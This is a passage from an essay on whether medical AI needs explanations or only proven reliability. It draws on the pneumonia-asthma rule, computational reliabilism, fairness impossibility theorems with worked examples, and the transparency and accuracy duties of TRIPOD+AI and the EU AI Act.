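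An explanation of a network can itself be unreliable or mislead its users. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes explanations produced after training as unstable and often unfaithful to the model's logic. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that an explanation can make it harder for users to recognise a wrong prediction. It also warns that clinicians may mistake a correlation in an explanation for a cause.

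Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that explanations can help people understand a model's general behaviour but not decide whether to trust it about one patient. Their reason, according to Cinà, Röber and colleagues in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025), is that users often can't tell whether an explanation of a single case makes sense, so they fall back on intuition. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases. The pneumonia researchers used their readable rules in a similar way, so the two sides disagree less about this case than one might expect.

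### Trusting a reliable process

According to Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer knows how the process works. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) applies this to computer simulations, which often involve more steps than any person could check. Under what Durán and Formanek call computational reliabilism, a scientist is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it. Unlike Goldman, they also expect the scientist to have reasons for thinking the simulation reliable.

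In a later chapter, Durán extended the theory from simulations to algorithms more broadly, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms* (2021) applies it to medical AI. Durán and Formanek name four sources of evidence for reliability, and we can ask what each would have shown about the asthma rule.

| Source of evidence | What it involves | What it would have shown about the asthma rule |
|---|---|---|
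| Verification and validation | Checking that the program carries out the intended mathematics and that its results match observations | No fault, if the observations came from the same hospitals |
| Robustness analysis | Checking whether models built in different ways agree | Support for the rule, since rule learning, logistic regression and the 2015 model all found that asthma lowers the risk |
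| History of success or failure | Looking at how similar methods have performed | Little, since hospitals had not yet used such models to decide whom to admit |
| Expert knowledge | Asking people who know the subject | The fault, once the experts could read the rule |

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge alone a rather weak source, and verification and validation a stronger one. In the pneumonia study, however, expert knowledge revealed a danger that verification and validation would not have revealed. Durán and Formanek can reasonably reply that the definition of validation they use requires a model to be accurate for its *intended* use. The intended use was to decide whom to send home, and a comparison with the records of patients who had received intensive care does not test the model's accuracy for that use.

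A randomised trial would test it by comparing patients whose doctors follow the model with patients whose doctors don't. But a trial could miss the harm too. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, 50 of them with asthma. Under usual care, 3 asthma patients and 100 others die. When doctors follow the model, 10 asthma patients and 90 others die. The model appears to have saved three lives overall, and only someone who counted the asthma patients separately would notice that their deaths had more than tripled. Researchers who had read the rule beforehand would know to count them separately, or would refuse to send them home.

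### When conditions change

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations can't replace trials, but think that trials aren't enough either. Trial patients often differ from the patients doctors see in practice, and results go out of date. A model may become unreliable when the input data change, or may depend on correlations that hold only in its training data. Explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before they test it on anyone, and can help doctors notice when a tested model goes wrong.

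The asthma rule is an extreme case of changed conditions because using the model changes them. The low risk it predicts is accurate only while doctors ignore the prediction and keep sending asthma patients to intensive care. Even a perfect record before the model was used would therefore not be evidence that its predictions would stay accurate once doctors acted on them.

How much an explanation helps depends on the kind of data. Cinà and colleagues point out that a single pixel has no meaning by itself. If a method highlights the part of a scan where a doctor sees a kidney, she can't tell whether the network responded to the kidney or to something else in the same place. Each entry in a health record, such as weight or glucose level, has a meaning by itself, so she can judge whether it makes sense for a prediction to depend on it.

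This reply to the reliabilists is right about the limits of past performance, but an explanation does not remove those limits. A doctor who learns that a prediction depends on asthma still has to find out why asthma patients did well and whether that will continue. She can use the explanation to identify these questions, but she needs knowledge of lung disease and hospital care to answer them.

Explanations can also help with the generality problem, an old difficulty for reliabilism. Any output belongs to many groups of outputs with different success rates, and reliabilists need to say which rate determines whether a belief based on the output is justified. For example, a prediction for an asthma patient belongs to the model's predictions for all patients, for asthma patients, and for asthma patients whom the hospital will send home. The model may be reliable for the first two groups but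 not for the third. If doctors know that a prediction depends heavily on asthma, and that asthma patients used to receive special treatment, they have a reason to judge the prediction by the third group's success rate.

### Reliable enough for whom?

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept the basic idea of computational reliabilism but argue that the process being assessed includes the computer's user. They describe a rescue robot whose screen might show "door, 100%". An inexperienced user may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one user and an unreliable one for another. The robot also maps radiation, and a police officer might use the map to search a suspected bomb laboratory. Its designers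 built the map for radiation from solid objects, and an officer who doesn't know this could walk into a contaminated room that looks safe on the map.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the more serious the mistakes, the more often a process has to be right to count as reliable. In their example, someone remembers that her bank opens on Saturdays. Her memory is good enough if being wrong would only mean a small fine, but she should check if a late deposit would be disastrous. Philosophers who deny that *knowledge* depends on the stakes can still accept that the stakes affect when it is reasonable to act, which is all a hospital needs. Either way, a 95% success rate does not by itself show that a network is reliable enough.

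Since most users can't assess a complex system themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. Developers would have to tell the certifiers what the system's main parts are, what problems they expect and what precautions they have taken. So even on this version of reliabilism, which was supposed to make transparency unnecessary, someone still needs to know roughly how the system works to know what kinds of errors to look for.

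### When standards for groups conflict

Schmidt and Blatt add that error rates for particular social groups matter as well as the overall rate. Measuring these rates may not be enough, because even a good network can't always meet every reasonable standard for groups at once.

Suppose a hospital uses a network to flag patients whose condition will get worse. In each of two groups of 1,000 patients, the network detects 80% of those who get worse, and 80% of the patients it flags do get worse (its precision). The groups differ only in how many patients get worse.

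| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who get worse | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged patients | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| Patients who do not get worse | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A patient who does not get worse is four times as likely to receive a false alarm in group A as in group B. This follows from arithmetic. Let $b$ be the base rate, the share of a group that gets worse, $t$ the detection rate and $v$ the precision. The network correctly flags a share $bt$ of the group. It flags a share $bt/v$ in total, so the false alarms make up $bt/v - bt$. Dividing this by $1-b$, the share that does not get worse, gives the false positive rate:

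$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t$$

If two groups have the same $v$ and $t$ but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the network raises no false alarms or detects nobody. To bring group A's rate down to 5% without changing the precision, the hospital would have to accept a detection rate of 20%, so the network would miss 400 of the 500 patients who get worse.

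Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in "Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact" (2017), in response to a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to commit another crime. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated 45% of Black defendants but only 23% of white ones as higher risk. The company that sold it replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true. When the groups reoffend at different rates, a program that meets the company's standard will usually fail ProPublica's.

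Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for probabilities in "Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores" (2016). Suppose a network is calibrated within each group. Its average probability for a group then equals the base rate $b$. If it gives an average of $x$ to the people for whom the event happens and $y$ to the others, then

$$bx + (1-b)y = b, \quad\text{so}\quad (1-b)\,y = b\,(1-x)$$

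If $x$ and $y$ are the same in two groups, this equation implies that the base rates are the same too, unless the network is perfect, with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$. So a network that is calibrated within each group usually can't also give the same average probability to people in both groups who turn out the same way.

These results hold for any method of prediction, including a doctor's judgement, so learning how a network works can't remove the conflict. Even if researchers discovered that the network never uses information about group membership, the false positive rates would still differ.

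One response, from the philosopher Brian Hedden in "On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness" (2021), is that some of these standards have little to do with fairness. In a simple version of his example, everyone in one room has a coin with a 60% chance of heads and everyone in another has a coin with a 40% chance. A predictor who knows each coin's bias predicts heads for the first room and tails for the second. Of the people whose coins land tails, everyone in the first room gets a false prediction of heads and nobody in the second does, yet the predictor does not seem to have treated anyone unfairly. Hedden concludes that calibration within groups may be necessary for fairness but equal false positive rates are not. The example is persuasive about coins, but it is less clear that it carries over to courts, where a false prediction can lead to a person being jailed and the recorded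 base rates partly reflect whom the police chose to arrest.

### What current rules require

Researchers who publish clinical prediction models can follow TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024. It asks them to explain how they measured performance, including calibration, to report results for important subgroups, and to describe any relevant treatments that the patients received. This last item would have alerted readers to the problem with asthma. But TRIPOD+AI is a reporting guideline and sets no minimum performance, so an article can follow it fully while reporting terrible calibration.

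The European Union's AI Act (2024) imposes duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough that the organisations using them can interpret their outputs and use those outputs appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also include information that helps explain the outputs, but only where the system can provide it. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, and the provider must declare the accuracy measures used.

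These duties do not apply yet. Most were originally due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

Neither article sets a required level of accuracy or specifies which measure a provider should use. A provider could report AUROC and leave out calibration, although doctors who act on a stated risk need it to be calibrated. Article 15 does address feedback loops, in which a system's outputs affect its later inputs, but only for systems that keep learning after release. It would not have covered the pneumonia networks, whose weights would have stayed fixed while the hospitals changed. If a provider reports false positive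 rates of 20% for one group and 5% for another, as the Act may require, the hospital still has to decide whether the difference is acceptable.
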